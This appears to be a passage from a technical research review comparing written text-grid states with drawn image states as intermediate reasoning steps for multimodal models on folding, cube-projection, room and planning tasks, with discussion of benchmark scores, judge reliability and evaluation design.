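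This separates the form of the states from the amount of practice more clearly than a single score at the end of training would. But the measurement is rough. With 480 test problems, an accuracy of around 30% has a standard error of about two points, so accuracies that look "about the same" could differ modestly. The number of puzzles is also an imperfect measure of how much the model had to learn from, because each drawn trace contains several pictures and the model trains on all of the numbers that encode them, including those for the outline of the paper.

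Wu and colleagues attribute the result to prior knowledge, since folding is common in videos but rarely described in words. A model trained on such data would need fewer examples with pictures. The failed trace, in which the model described a reflection incorrectly in words, fits this account.

This explanation has two weak points. First, the puzzles use flat diagrams with coloured shapes, and a model that has seen hands fold real paper does not necessarily know how to update a diagram. Second, the explanation needs evidence that text lacks the relevant knowledge. Reflecting a row of a grid across a vertical crease means reversing a list and swapping two words, which takes little knowledge of paper, and the internet has a lot of text and code about reversing lists.

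### Knowledge of folding or an awkward notation?

The written states may instead have done badly because of this particular notation. The two grids separate each hole from its shape. They are long, and a model writes them row by row, so squares that touch vertically on the sheet are far apart in the text. They also have no entry for half a square. With a better notation, written states might need no more examples than pictures do.

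The two explanations overlap, since a notation is awkward for a model partly because the model has seen little text in it. They differ on whether the model lacks knowledge of how a sheet unfolds or skill with the grids. The result with fewer examples does not settle this, because either gap would make written states slower to learn.

Experiments with text grids give some support to the rival explanation. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) asked language models to reflect text grids across an axis. On the five smallest grid sizes, GPT-4o was right 6% of the time, GPT-4.1 14%, and Claude 62%, or 70% with a moderate amount of reasoning. All of them scored 0% on the five largest sizes, which went up to 200 by 200. The study attributes much of this to models misreading the grid. The Claude models' working was internally consistent, so their errors seem to have come from reading, while the OpenAI models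 also made calculation mistakes. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle small grids much better, but BAGEL is also from 2025 and is much smaller than the models tested.

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), by contrast, favours Wu and colleagues' explanation. It gave models a string of characters as text and asked what the string would become after a 180-degree rotation. Models could easily read both the original and rotated strings, but they had trouble predicting one from the other, especially when the string had several characters. Plain text is a very familiar notation, so the difficulty was in the transformation. However, rotating letters is not the same as reflecting holes.

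MentalBlackboard's results are harder to interpret. Its text version gives each square two entries, one for each triangular half, so it can represent diagonal folds. o3 got 25% of the problems completely right with text and 10% with images, while Claude Opus 4.1 got 17% with text and 3% with images. Some of that gain comes from an easier task, because the text version omits the direction of the holes. This omission doesn't affect the location scores, which were also higher with text than with images, at 50% versus 41% for o3 and 38% versus 31% for Claude Opus 4.1. There was almost no difference for GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o.

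So text grids are not always a handicap, at least for strong models that read them. But these models received the folds as text and could reason about them in any format, whereas Wu and colleagues' models received a picture and had to write a new grid after every step. The advantage of text in MentalBlackboard may only reflect models' trouble reading folds from images. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) isolates this reading step by showing models a grid of coloured squares and a key that gives each colour a number, then having them write the numbers in the right places. Running the same test on BAGEL with folded sheets would show how many written traces are wrong before the first unfolding.

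An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping the puzzles and the model fixed and varying only the notation. The first version would use the present pair of grids, the second would merge them into a single grid with an arrow for each triangle, and the third would list the holes in sentences, such as "row 2, column 3, pointing right". If the notation is the problem, one of these should come close to the accuracy of drawn states with the same number of examples. All three should be clearly less accurate if the problem is knowledge of folding.

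*Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) has most of the materials for such a comparison. It trains models to draw spatial layouts with text characters, and its dataset includes three styles, from bare characters to boxes with borders. Its experiments use only one style, so they don't show how much the choice of style matters.

Varying only the text would leave doubt, because someone could always propose a better notation, so it would help to vary the pictures too. The experimenter could replace the drawing of the sheet with a block of coloured squares, in which one colour means no paper, another means a left-pointing triangle, and so on. The model would still generate an image with every square in its place, but the image would no longer look like paper, and mirroring it would no longer reverse the triangles. Most of the advantage of drawing should disappear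 if it comes from the model having seen paper fold, but remain if it comes from avoiding long grids of text.

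## Cube projection: written views measured against drawn views

Wu and colleagues did measure fidelity on one task, cube projection. It suits this measurement because the trace needs only one kind of intermediate state, a flat view of a stack of cubes from a side the puzzle does not show.

Each puzzle has a stack of cubes in two colours, on a square grid of three to five cells a side. The model gets an oblique view from the front left or front right and two straight-on views, such as the top and the right side. It must work out how many cubes of one colour could be visible from another side. The word "could" is needed because the three pictures may hide some of the cubes on that side, leaving their colour unknown. The training traces mark these cubes in white in drawn views and with an asterisk in written ones.

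### A stack with one hidden cube

The numbers below are the heights of the columns in a small stack of cubes, seen from above. No cube floats, so a column of height three contains three cubes.

```
           left   middle   right
back         3       1       0
middle       1       1       0
front        0       2       1
```

Only the tallest column in each row affects the outline from the side. Someone standing to the right of the stack has the front row on their left, so the right view is 2, 1, 3. Someone standing to the left has the back row on their left, so the left view is the mirror image, 3, 1, 2.

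Suppose three of the nine cubes are red: the one at the front right, the one in the centre, and the one at the top of the tall column. In the views below, O is a red cube, X is a cube of the other colour, and the asterisk is an uncertain cube.

```
Right view     Left view

.  .  O        O  .  .
X  .  X        X  .  X
O  O  X        *  X  X
```

The puzzle shows the stack obliquely from the front right, from the top and from the right, and asks about the view from the left. The bottom cube of the tall column is hidden in all three pictures because other cubes cover its front, right side and top, but it is visible from the left. That view therefore has one cube that is certainly red, and the hidden cube might be red too, so up to two red cubes could be visible.

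A model that copies the right view without mirroring it would give the left view as 2, 1, 3. This view is wrong but still has six squares, so the model would correctly answer a question about the number of squares. It would probably get a question about colour wrong, because only the three upper squares show the same cubes from both sides. Two of the bottom cubes seen from the right are red, and none of those seen from the left is known to be red.

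Mirroring the outline does not fix the colours, as the third row of this table shows.

| Left view in the trace | Outline | Squares | Red cubes that could be visible | Outline correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct view | 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 1 or 2 | Yes |
| Right view, copied without mirroring | 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 3 | No |
| Right view, mirrored with its colours | 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| Correct view with the last two columns swapped | 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 1 or 2 | No |

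A correct outline can thus lead to a wrong answer, and a wrong outline can lead to a correct one.

### Near zero against more than half

To measure fidelity, Wu and colleagues generated new stacks of three to six cubes a side and compared the view in each trace with the true view. The six-cube stacks were larger than any in the training data. They compared only the shapes, because colours are particularly hard to infer in large stacks.

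Even by this lenient standard, the fidelity of the written views fell to near zero, while that of the drawn views stayed above 50% at every size.

About half of the test items asked for the side opposite one of the given views, so the correct outline was a mirror image of a picture the model already had. This makes the written result more surprising, since mirroring a grid of characters only requires reversing each row. It also makes the drawn result less impressive, because a model that could only mirror pictures would score about 50%. The published scores are broken down by stack size, not by question type, so they don't show how well the drawn views did on the other half.

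Those other items require the model to combine pictures. If the puzzle above asked for the front view instead, the right view would show that a stack in the back row is three cubes high, and the top view would show two occupied squares in that row. Only the oblique view shows which of the two squares holds the tall stack.

As with folding, Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to prior knowledge, in this case from videos of objects turning. They may well be right, but the written task again has an extra step, because the model must first transcribe the picture into characters. A model that generates images might flip the picture without identifying the individual squares. An experimenter could test the effect of transcription by giving the model the two straight-on views as character grids. If written fidelity rose sharply on the mirror items, transcription would have been the main problem.

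### A smaller difference in accuracy

Drawn views also led to more correct answers at every stack size, but by a smaller margin. Wu and colleagues report an improvement of about 10% for stacks of size six.

If that means ten percentage points, a correct outline seems to help surprisingly little. If it raises the chance of a correct answer by the same amount for written and drawn views, that amount is less than 20 points, because a difference of more than 50 points in fidelity produces a difference of 10 points in accuracy. This is a rough calculation, because the two kinds of trace differ in other ways too.

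One reason is that the answer depends on colour, which the fidelity test ignored. The four answer options also hide errors, since a model with a poor view of the stack can often do better than guess. In the example that Wu and colleagues print, the correct view has two cubes that are certainly red and two uncertain ones, so any number from two to four is possible. The options are 4, 6, 5 and 0. A model that detects any red cube can rule out 0. If it leaves out the uncertain cubes, it counts two, which is not an option, and will probably choose 4 as the nearest remaining option.

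BAGEL scored 76.8% on the standard cube test with drawn views. If it either solved each problem or guessed at random among the four options, it solved about 69% of the problems.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a range of vision-language models on the same test in *Perceive, Interact, Reason*. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 55.0%, the score expected from a model that knew the answer 40% of the time and guessed otherwise. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, scored 51.0%, well above GPT-5 at 32.9%. The largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 38.5%, while the 32-billion version scored 48.1% and the 8-billion version scored 21.2%, below chance. These scores bear little relation to general ability and may partly reflect how each model chooses among options when it is unsure. They are also a poor comparison for BAGEL, which had trained on such puzzles.

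### Two ways of scoring a view

Wu and colleagues scored the fidelity of written views by matching strings of characters against the correct views. For drawn views, they had Gemini 3 Pro compare the generated image with the correct one. Each method could have widened the gap between the written and drawn scores.

A string match normally gives no credit for a partly correct answer. The view of a stack of size six has up to 36 squares. If a model wrote each square correctly 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, its whole view would be correct 39% of the time at size three, 7% at size five and 2% at size six. A model could therefore score near zero even if its grids were mostly right. Depending on how strict the pattern was, a missing border or an extra space might also have counted as an error.

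Drawn views have just as many squares to get right as written ones, but a model comparing two pictures may overlook one missing square. It may also miss the most likely error in this task, which is copying an outline without mirroring it. The copy has the same number of squares as the correct view and looks much like it. In a written view, a string match will catch this error unless the outline is symmetrical.

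The fidelity scores and the accuracy scores by stack size also come from different stages of training. Wu and colleagues measured fidelity after supervised fine-tuning because the malformed grids that appeared after reinforcement learning would have lowered written fidelity for an uninteresting reason. They measured accuracy after reinforcement learning because fine-tuned models sometimes failed at simple verbal steps such as counting, which obscured the effect of the views on accuracy.

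Each choice is sensible on its own, but together they make it impossible to pair the fidelity and accuracy scores for the written views. A model with near-zero fidelity did not necessarily achieve the accuracy plotted beside it. Its grids could have improved or worsened between the two measurements, or it could have stopped relying on them. The drawn views are less affected because the second stage of training kept image generation close to its earlier state.

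### How reliable is a model as a judge?

The best available evidence on judges like Gemini 3 Pro comes from *VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of generated videos. Six vision-language models, set to minimise randomness, scored the same videos more than once. The score changed on 55% to 93% of the videos, depending on the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a close relative of the judge in the cube study, was the least consistent. Its scores changed on 93% of the videos, by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other judges' largest changes ranged from 0.09 to 0.16.

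The judges also scored some incorrect videos too high and some correct ones too low. In one puzzle, the video changed the sizes and colours of rings that should have stayed the same, but judges still gave it scores such as 0.78 and 0.93. In another, the video completed a pattern correctly, but the judges' scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.80.

Xu and colleagues also compared the judges with people. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with individual human preferences 52% of the time and GPT-5.5 54% of the time. Because people disagree with one another, agreement could reach at most 77%. The study's rule-based scorers reached just over 60%. The researchers were promoting those scorers as an alternative to model judges, but the consistency test doesn't depend on them.

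These figures do not apply directly to the cube views. The judges in the video study gave fine-grained scores, so a shift from 0.80 to 0.82 counted as a change. A judge that only decides whether two shapes match would change its verdict much less often. Comparing two flat diagrams is also easier than checking a whole video against the rules of a puzzle. The finding that these models overlook decisive errors, and err in both directions, still applies.

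It is possible to work out how bad the judge would have to be to create the gap by itself. Let *f* be the true fidelity of the drawn views, *a* the share of wrong views that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of correct views that it rejects. The fidelity that the judge reports is then

reported = *f*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *f*)*a*

and solving for *f* gives

*f* = (reported − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

Suppose the reported figure is 50%. If the judge accepts a fifth of wrong views and never rejects a correct one, the true fidelity is 37.5%. If it also rejects a fifth of correct views, the errors cancel out and the true fidelity is 50%. The drawn views would be as bad as the written ones only if the judge accepted about half of the wrong views.

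That seems unlikely if the wrong views were badly wrong, but less so if most of them were wrong by only a square or two, or if the judge often failed to notice that a view hadn't been mirrored. The drawn views were very probably more accurate than the written ones, but the size of the difference is much less certain, especially since a more forgiving measure might also have raised the written score.

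### What a fair test would involve

A fair test would convert both kinds of view into the same form before scoring them. The drawn views are simple diagrams with flat colours on a regular grid, so a short program could usually find the outline, divide it into cells and record which ones are filled. Xu and colleagues built similar scorers, which use standard image processing to extract the position, shape, colour and number of objects, then apply fixed rules for each task. These scorers give the same score every time. A second program could read the written grids into the same kind of table of filled and empty cells, ignoring stray spaces and counting malformed grids separately.

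The experimenter could then report how many views of each kind are completely correct and what share of their cells is correct. Counting the wrong views that match the mirror image of the correct view would show how often a model copies. The experimenter should take these scores from the same models as the accuracy scores and keep the mirror items separate.

Some drawings may be too blurred for a program to read. For those, the experimenter could render the written grids as images, mix them with the drawn ones and show them all to one judge. The judge should first judge pairs with known answers, including unmirrored copies and views with one square missing. Its error rates on those pairs would give *a* and *b* in the formula above.

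A single judge model is not enough, even if it does well on such pairs. *SpatiaLQA* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step spatial reasoning, found that scores varied significantly depending on which model judged them, although its judges assessed written steps and not images. *Same Space or Not* used people to back up its model judges. Ten instances of Claude Opus 5 screened the explanations that accompanied correct choices, and people judged all the same explanations without seeing the models' verdicts.

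### Supplying correct views as text

Low written fidelity shows that BAGEL was bad at producing the views in text, not that a correct view would be less useful in text than in a picture. In *3ViewSense*, Zhan, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested how well models use written views supplied to them. They showed vision-language models one picture of a stack of blocks and asked how many blocks it contained. In a second condition, they added a text description of the stack's front, left and top views. The table shows accuracy for seven of the ten models on 500 problems.

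| Model | Picture alone (%) | Picture and written views (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.0 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.8 | 43.8 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 18.2 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.2 | 15.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 15.6 | 16.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 15.0 | 10.8 |

Written views helped the stronger models, more than tripling Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. They made almost no difference to some small open models, and GLM-4.1V-9B did worse with them. Even the best model was still wrong more than half the time.

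Counting blocks from three views takes some reasoning. In the stack with the hidden cube, the left view shows that nothing in the middle row is more than one cube high, so the two columns there have one cube each. The heights in the front view are 3, 2 and 1, so the column at the front right has one cube. The front row reaches a height of two, so its middle column must have two cubes. The column at the back left must have three. The last column, in the middle of the back row, could have one cube or two, because other columns hide the difference from the front and side. The three straight-on views fit both nine cubes and ten, and only an oblique view can show which is correct.

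Zhan and colleagues removed such stacks from their synthetic data. They kept a stack only if each of its columns met one of two conditions. A column one cube high had to stand in a line, left to right or front to back, with no column taller than one cube. A taller column had to be taller than every other column in at least one of its two lines. The uncertain column in the example meets neither condition.

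Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the benefit of written views. The filter ensures that the three views determine the number of blocks, but not that the single picture does, so in some problems the text may have supplied information missing from the picture. Also, one format that Zhan and colleagues used for training lists blocks by their coordinates, including blocks hidden from the side being described. If the descriptions in this test had the same format, they contained more information than a true view would.

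### Writing the views without help

Showing models how to work out the views helped much less than supplying the views. Zhan and colleagues gave models a few worked examples of reasoning from three views, but not the views for the test problem. Only the strongest commercial models improved, by limited amounts, and most of the open models did worse. Together with the gains from supplied views, this suggests that producing a correct view is harder than using one, which is consistent with the low fidelity of written views in the cube study.

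Training can overcome this difficulty, at least for familiar stacks. Zhan and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 19,500 examples to write the three views from a single picture, then on 21,000 examples of reasoning from the views. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on checked answers. Accuracy on block counting rose from 6.2% to 33.4% after the first two stages and to 95.0% after the third. On less regular piles of blocks from a sandbox game engine, accuracy rose less, from 21.2% to between 33% and 39%.

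The first of these results counts against any claim that text cannot support reasoning about cube stacks. It also suggests that the picture alone usually contains enough information to find the answer, so the supplied views probably did more than fill in missing information. But this model was trained on many more examples than the 2,500 that Wu and colleagues used, and it started from a different base model. Its reasoning traces also described the views in ordinary phrases about rows, layers and hidden blocks, without grids or coordinates. Rerunning the cube comparison with more examples and this kind of wording would show whether drawn views keep their advantage.

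Zhan and colleagues also looked for where untrained models fail. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to read the number of blocks from the numerical features that the image-reading part of Qwen3-VL-4B produces. The probe was right 55.8% of the time, while the whole model was right only 6.2% of the time. The answers ranged from 2 to 38, so guessing can't account for the probe's score. The researchers conclude that the model takes in enough information about the stack but fails to use it.

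The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which was trained on this exact task while the model was not. It still shows that much of the relevant information survives the first stage of processing, so a wrong written view doesn't necessarily mean that the information was lost at that stage.

The tools that Li and colleagues gave their model address the earlier stage, taking in the picture. They can read text in the picture, enlarge part of it or draw on it, but they don't generate a new view of the stack. On a sample of about 48 problems, a tenth of the cube test, the model scored 35.4% with tools and 22.9% when it reasoned without them, a difference of six problems. It used tools on three quarters of the problems, most often to read text such as the labels on the views. Knowing which picture is the left view is useful, but the model still has to work out the missing side itself.

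A model can learn to answer these problems accurately without writing the views. Zhan and colleagues trained another version of their model on the same problems with only the final answers, and without reinforcement learning. It averaged 80.3% on the counting and position tasks in their dataset, compared with 70.3% for a version that learned to reason from the views. On two outside tests of spatial reasoning, where the untrained model had scored 22.2% and 35.5%, the answer-only version fell to 1.3% and 7.2%, while the version that reasoned from views scored 21.2% and 34.1%. At this stage, learning to reason from views had preserved the model's existing ability without adding to it.

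## How generated images go wrong and when they mislead

On cube projection, more than half of the drawn views had the right outline, but many could still have been wrong. If a model draws a state and then gives a wrong answer, the cause may be a *generation error*, where the intermediate image is wrong, or an *interpretation error*, where the model reaches a wrong conclusion from an image that may itself be correct.

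### Wrong shapes, lost detail and invented content

Two of the drawn cube views that Wu and colleagues print have slightly wrong shapes, and a third has the wrong colours. These errors resemble those in a written grid, since each amounts to a wrong square. Wrong colours probably lead to more wrong answers, because the questions ask about colour.

Drawings of rooms go wrong in other ways. In one example, the model is given two photographs of a room and has to work out which way to go for the television after coming in through a white door. It draws three new views, one from further forward, one turned to the left and one from further back. Wu and colleagues use this trace to illustrate blur and corrupted details, but the trace also seems to contain an interpretation error. The model's reasoning places the television to the left of someone facing the door, and its answer is "left". A person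 who has just come in has the door behind them, so left and right should swap.

Two features of the training may contribute to the blur. The training images for rooms came from another BAGEL model that had learned to draw new views, so the model was learning to imitate predictions, whereas a program drew the images for folding and cubes. The room views were also at most 512 pixels a side, half the limit for folding and cubes.

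The clearest examples of invented content come from mathematical diagrams. *Model Guides You How to Draw* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows a model redrawing a three-by-three lattice as a two-by-two one and adding polygons that the input does not contain. In another problem, the model drew an irregular outline that didn't close, then reasoned from an edge that existed only in its drawing and got the answer wrong. For 92% of the text tokens after the drawing, the model put more attention on the drawing than on the original diagram. Attention is the weight a network puts on earlier parts of the sequence when it processes a new one. This fits the idea that the model relied on the drawing instead of the original, although attention alone doesn't prove it.

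### Having to draw something definite

In writing, a model can say that a cube's colour is unknown or that a column is one or two cubes high, or it can leave the column out. An image generator has to give every pixel a value. If the model draws the scene as if the camera had turned 45 degrees to the left, much of the new view lies outside the original photograph, but the drawing must still show something there. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *UniG2U-Bench* that drawing first "forces a definitive visual hypothesis", which a model can avoid by answering directly.

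Blur may sometimes leave part of an image's content open by accident. BAGEL's training penalises the squared error of each predicted direction from noise to image. When several pictures are possible, the best early prediction therefore points towards their average, which is blurred. Later steps should settle on one picture, but an imperfect model may not do so. A viewer can't tell from the finished image whether a patch is blurred because its content is unknown or because it is badly drawn.

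Drawings can also express uncertainty. The cube traces, for example, mark cubes of unknown colour in white. This works because the diagrams use only two other colours and the training examples teach the model what white means. Marking unknowns this way would be harder in a realistic room, where a white patch could be a wall. A model could learn to paint unseen areas in a colour rarely found in rooms, but it would need training examples that do this.

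Models also don't necessarily use the freedom that text gives them to be vague. In one of the traces without drawn views in Wu and colleagues' paper, a model looking for a black chair writes that it will turn the camera to the left, and then that "this new view shows a desk and a window", although there is no new view. The text is as definite as a drawing would have been, and it gives a reader less to examine.

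### Where drawn views of rooms helped

The room questions come from a test called MMSI-Bench. Wu and colleagues' results by question type show which types account for the small overall gain from drawing.

| What the question relates | No explicit states (%) | Drawn views (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and object | 46.5 | 60.9 |
| Camera and region | 37.3 | 54.4 |
| Two camera positions | 33.1 | 29.6 |
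| Two objects | 31.2 | 29.5 |
| Two regions | 31.8 | 31.6 |
| Object and region | 29.1 | 25.8 |

With about 87 questions of each type, the largest loss amounts to about three questions, so the small losses could easily be chance.

The gains are on questions that a rough drawing can answer. To find where the chair is relative to the camera, the model turns the imaginary camera until the chair comes into view, and the direction of the turn is the answer. A blurred chair is good enough for this. To find where the chair is relative to the door, the model has to reason further in text after drawing the view, which it does poorly. The choice of examples may also matter, since the researchers say they concentrated on the two types that improved.

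### Drawing first often lowered accuracy

BAGEL had special training for these tasks. In March 2026, Wen and colleagues published a broader test of models without such training. They gave more than 30 models 3,000 problems, ranging from charts and geometry to sliding puzzles. Where possible, each unified model answered once directly and once after generating an image as an intermediate step.

Seven unified models have overall scores both with and without drawing first. Drawing first lowered the scores of six, by between 0.1 points (OmniGen2) and 8.0 points (Ovis-U1), and raised BAGEL's from 35.8% to 36.1%. Ovis-U1 did worst on charts, where its accuracy fell from 90% to 32%. Charts are poorly suited to redrawing because the answer usually depends on exact values already in the original.

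Better images did not improve accuracy. When GPT-4o worked with a separate image generator, its overall accuracy fell from 39.0% to 35.4%. On spatial questions it fell from 36% to 27%, even though GPT-4o rated those images 4.35 out of 5 for carrying out the intended drawing. On geometry questions it rated the images 4.69, and accuracy stayed at 27%. Because GPT-4o both rated the images and answered the questions, it may have missed the same mistakes each time.

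Drawing helped with some puzzles. Six of the seven models improved on multi-step spatial questions. BAGEL's accuracy rose from 2.1% to 28.1% on mazes and from 0.9% to 19.5% on sliding puzzles, although Ovis-U1's accuracy on sliding puzzles fell from 33.4% to 0.7%. On both mazes and sliding puzzles, the models drew a new state after every move, which can raise scores for a reason unrelated to the drawings.

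### Six planning tasks

Zhu and colleagues found that reason while building VGAU-Diag, a set of planning puzzles they published in August 2026. The models have to solve mazes and Sokoban puzzles, list the letters along a path, and clear a board by removing matching pairs of fruit (Onet). They also have to slide parked cars aside to let a red one out, and slide blocks until the largest reaches its goal (Klotski). Each task has 100 problems at three levels of difficulty, based on solution length. An easy maze takes at most six moves and a hard one takes 18 to 30. The model must give a complete solution, so guessing rarely works. On most tasks, the main results count only the shortest possible solutions.

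The models drew the state after each move, the solution, or a coordinate grid over the starting picture. The grid only makes the starting picture easier to read, so it is not an intermediate state.

In the version with a drawing after each move, the models originally made exactly as many drawings as the shortest solution has moves, which gave away the length of the answer. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because the method still scored surprisingly well when random noise replaced the drawings. Show-o2 solved 56.6% of the easy parking puzzles under the original procedure and none when it had to decide for itself when to stop. LLaDA2.0-Uni fell from 40% to zero. The original procedure followed that of earlier tests, including UniG2U-Bench, so BAGEL's gains there on mazes and sliding puzzles may also come from the leaked solution length.

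The grids gave steadier results. The table averages each model's scores over the six tasks. Some of the grids are *oracle images*, correct images that the experimenter supplies in place of the model's own. Nano Banana 2 is a Google image model that the study treats as a unified model. Qwen3.6-Plus is a vision-language model, so it has no score with its own grid.

| Model | Easy, text only (%) | Easy, own grid (%) | Easy, correct grid (%) | Medium, correct grid (%) | Hard, correct grid (%) |
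|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 2.5 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LongCat-Next | 5.8 | 9.2 | 29.2 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 22.5 | 45.0 | 72.5 | 28.3 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.7 | – | 94.2 | 72.8 | 40.3 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that drawing helps only on easier problems. This is nearly true of the open unified models, which scored at or close to zero on all harder problems even when given a correct grid. But correct grids helped Nano Banana 2 at the harder levels, where it averaged under 4% with text alone. Nobody knows how much its own grids would have helped there, because the researchers tested the models' own images only on easy problems.

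They also conclude that the main bottleneck is understanding images, not generating them. They tested eight open unified models on six tasks, comparing each model's score with its own grids to its score with correct ones. The correct grids gave a higher score in only 12 of the 48 comparisons, but in 28 the model scored zero with either grid, so correct grids did better in 12 of the remaining 20. This suggests that many of these models are too weak at the puzzles for any picture to help, but that once a model can solve some of them, the quality of its drawing matters a good deal. The zeros don't all reflect poor understanding of images either, since a model can read a board perfectly and still fail to plan the moves.

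### Noise, plausible mistakes and correct pictures

Zhu and colleagues gave the same pictures to Qwen models of different sizes to separate the quality of a picture from a model's ability to use it. The pictures ranged from random noise, to images from other puzzles, to grids drawn by increasingly capable generators. The table shows accuracy on easy mazes.

| Picture supplied | Qwen3.5-9B (%) | Qwen3.5-27B (%) | Qwen3.6-Plus (%) |
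|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| Random noise | 8.3 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Picture of a different maze | 5.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Grid by Qwen-Image | 0.0 | 1.6 | 38.3 |
| Grid by Qwen-Image-Edit | 26.6 | 31.6 | 58.3 |
| Grid by Nano Banana 2 | 45.0 | 58.3 | 83.3 |
| Correct grid | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The paper describes three stages: noise distracts the model, a plausible but wrong picture misleads it, and an accurate picture helps it. A wrong picture does more harm than noise because the model takes walls and openings from a maze it is not supposed to solve. The difference is clearest in Qwen3.6-Plus, which lost 10 points with noise and 55 with a picture of the wrong maze.

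A generated picture has to be better to help a model that already reads the original puzzle fairly well, because that model has more to lose from a flawed copy. Grids from Qwen-Image-Edit made almost no difference to the 9-billion-parameter model, which solved a quarter of the mazes from the original picture, but they lowered the 27-billion-parameter model's score by 28 points. Even Nano Banana 2's grids didn't help the larger model.

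The pattern is less consistent on the other two tasks the researchers tested this way. On easy parking puzzles, noise raised Qwen3.6-Plus's score from 70% to 88.3%, and pictures of the wrong puzzle raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score from 25% to 41.6%. Scores on these sets change in steps of five points per run, which implies only 20 easy problems per task, so some of this may be chance. Even so, the exceptions are evidence against treating the three stages as a general rule. Accurate pictures helped in most cases, but the order of the first two stages varied.

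### Written and drawn errors compared

Few experiments have compared a wrong written state with a wrong drawn state under the same conditions, so most of the contrasts below are inferences from printed traces and from how each medium works.

| Contrast | Written states | Drawn states | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outlines on cube projection | Near zero | Above 50% | Measured, but with a different scoring method for each |
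| Where errors sit | In single entries, such as a hole or a direction | In single squares, but also in bent edges, blur and added objects | Inferred from examples |
| Checking by program | Easy if the format is valid | Feasible for flat diagrams, hard for rooms | Inferred |
| Checking by eye | Slow, entry by entry | Quick for large errors, unreliable for small ones | Inferred |
| Conflict with the surrounding text | Happens | Happens | Seen in single traces, rates unknown |
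| Harm from a wrong state or picture | No matching test | Up to 58 points lost on easy mazes | Measured for pictures only |

Checking a drawn room is hard for a more basic reason than image processing, which is that there is no correct image to compare it with. A program that unfolds paper can produce the correct next state, but two photographs of a room don't include the view from the viewpoint the model chose. A checker can only test whether the drawing is consistent with those photographs, and any part of the room that neither one shows could look like almost anything.

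Whether a human reader can spot an error more easily in an image than in a written grid depends on the error. Anyone can see that a blue rectangle is not a depth view, but a person, like a judge model, may overlook a missing square or a view that should have been mirrored. Errors in a written grid are all visible, but none stands out, so a reader has to check all 64 entries.

A conflict between the text and the state could serve as a warning, whether the state is written or drawn. In the written folding trace, the grid had a diamond where the text had a square, and a program could catch that by comparing the two words. Catching the same conflict in a drawing requires a model that can recognise the shape. But a conflict doesn't show whether the text or the state is wrong. The text was wrong in the drawn folding trace, and the overlay was wrong in Gu and colleagues' festival example.

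The last row of the table would be fairly easy to complete. An experimenter could give the Qwen models the wrong maze as a character grid instead of a picture and see whether they lose as much accuracy.

### Rewarding better images and skipping bad ones

Wu and colleagues' reinforcement learning trained only the text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process*, extend it to the images with a method called BRAID. A vision-language model scores each intermediate image on four criteria:

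- whether the image carries out the intended change correctly
- whether it is coherent and free of hallucinated content
- whether it provides useful evidence for the answer
- whether it is unlikely to mislead

The training signal for an image combines these scores with the reward for the final answer:

*A*(image) = *A*(answer) + λ Σ (*r*ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the image's score on criterion *i*, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that score over all the images from a group of attempts at the same problem. λ is the weight given to the judge's scores. *A*(answer) is high when the attempt's final answer did better than the group's average. Training makes the image generator more likely to produce images with a high *A* and less likely to produce those with a low one.

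The trained model scored an average of 5.73 points higher than BAGEL across seven benchmarks. It gained 14.00 points on SAT, a test of spatial reasoning, and 10.76 on V\*Bench, which requires finding small details in large pictures. These gains come from the full training, not the image reward alone. The method also depends on a judge, and judges tend to overlook plausible errors, which did the most damage on the mazes.

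Gao and colleagues leave the generator unchanged and try to stop it from producing unhelpful images. To measure how often images help, they first took two versions of BAGEL trained to draw while solving mathematics problems, and continued each trace with and without its image. For one version, MathCanvas, the image turned a wrong answer into a right one in 27.1% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 25.5%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since continuing the same trace twice can produce two different answers. In 16 attempts at each problem, 40.5% of the problems had at least one image that helped and at least one that hurt, so the problem alone doesn't determine whether drawing will help.

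Their method, AdaViG, decides while the model is still drawing. After five steps of turning noise into an image, it measures what the emerging image attends to. Let *T* be its attention to the preceding text and *P* its attention to the input picture. The first signal is

*I* = *T* / (*T* + *P*)

which is high when the image follows a plan in the text. The second, *F*, is the attention to the part of the input picture's encoding that the model uses for reading images. The gate stops the drawing only if both signals are low, which for MathCanvas means *I* below 0.6 and *F* below 0.01. The model then carries on in text.

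This raised accuracy by up to 5.7% and cut the computation used for images by 25% to 91%, without further training. Gao and colleagues call *F* "visual fidelity", but it measures where the image gets its information, not whether the image is correct. A cube view copied from the opposite side without mirroring would probably have a high *F* and pass the gate.

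## Whether models use the states they produce

AdaViG's gate evaluates a drawing by what went into it, but does not test whether the model then uses the drawing. Testing that requires an *intervention*, in which an experimenter removes, corrupts or replaces part of the trace and measures how the answer changes.

### Four ways to change a state

In the earlier example, a sheet folded in half twice and punched once has two holes when half open and four when fully open. A model draws the half-open sheet, and an experimenter changes the drawing before the model continues.

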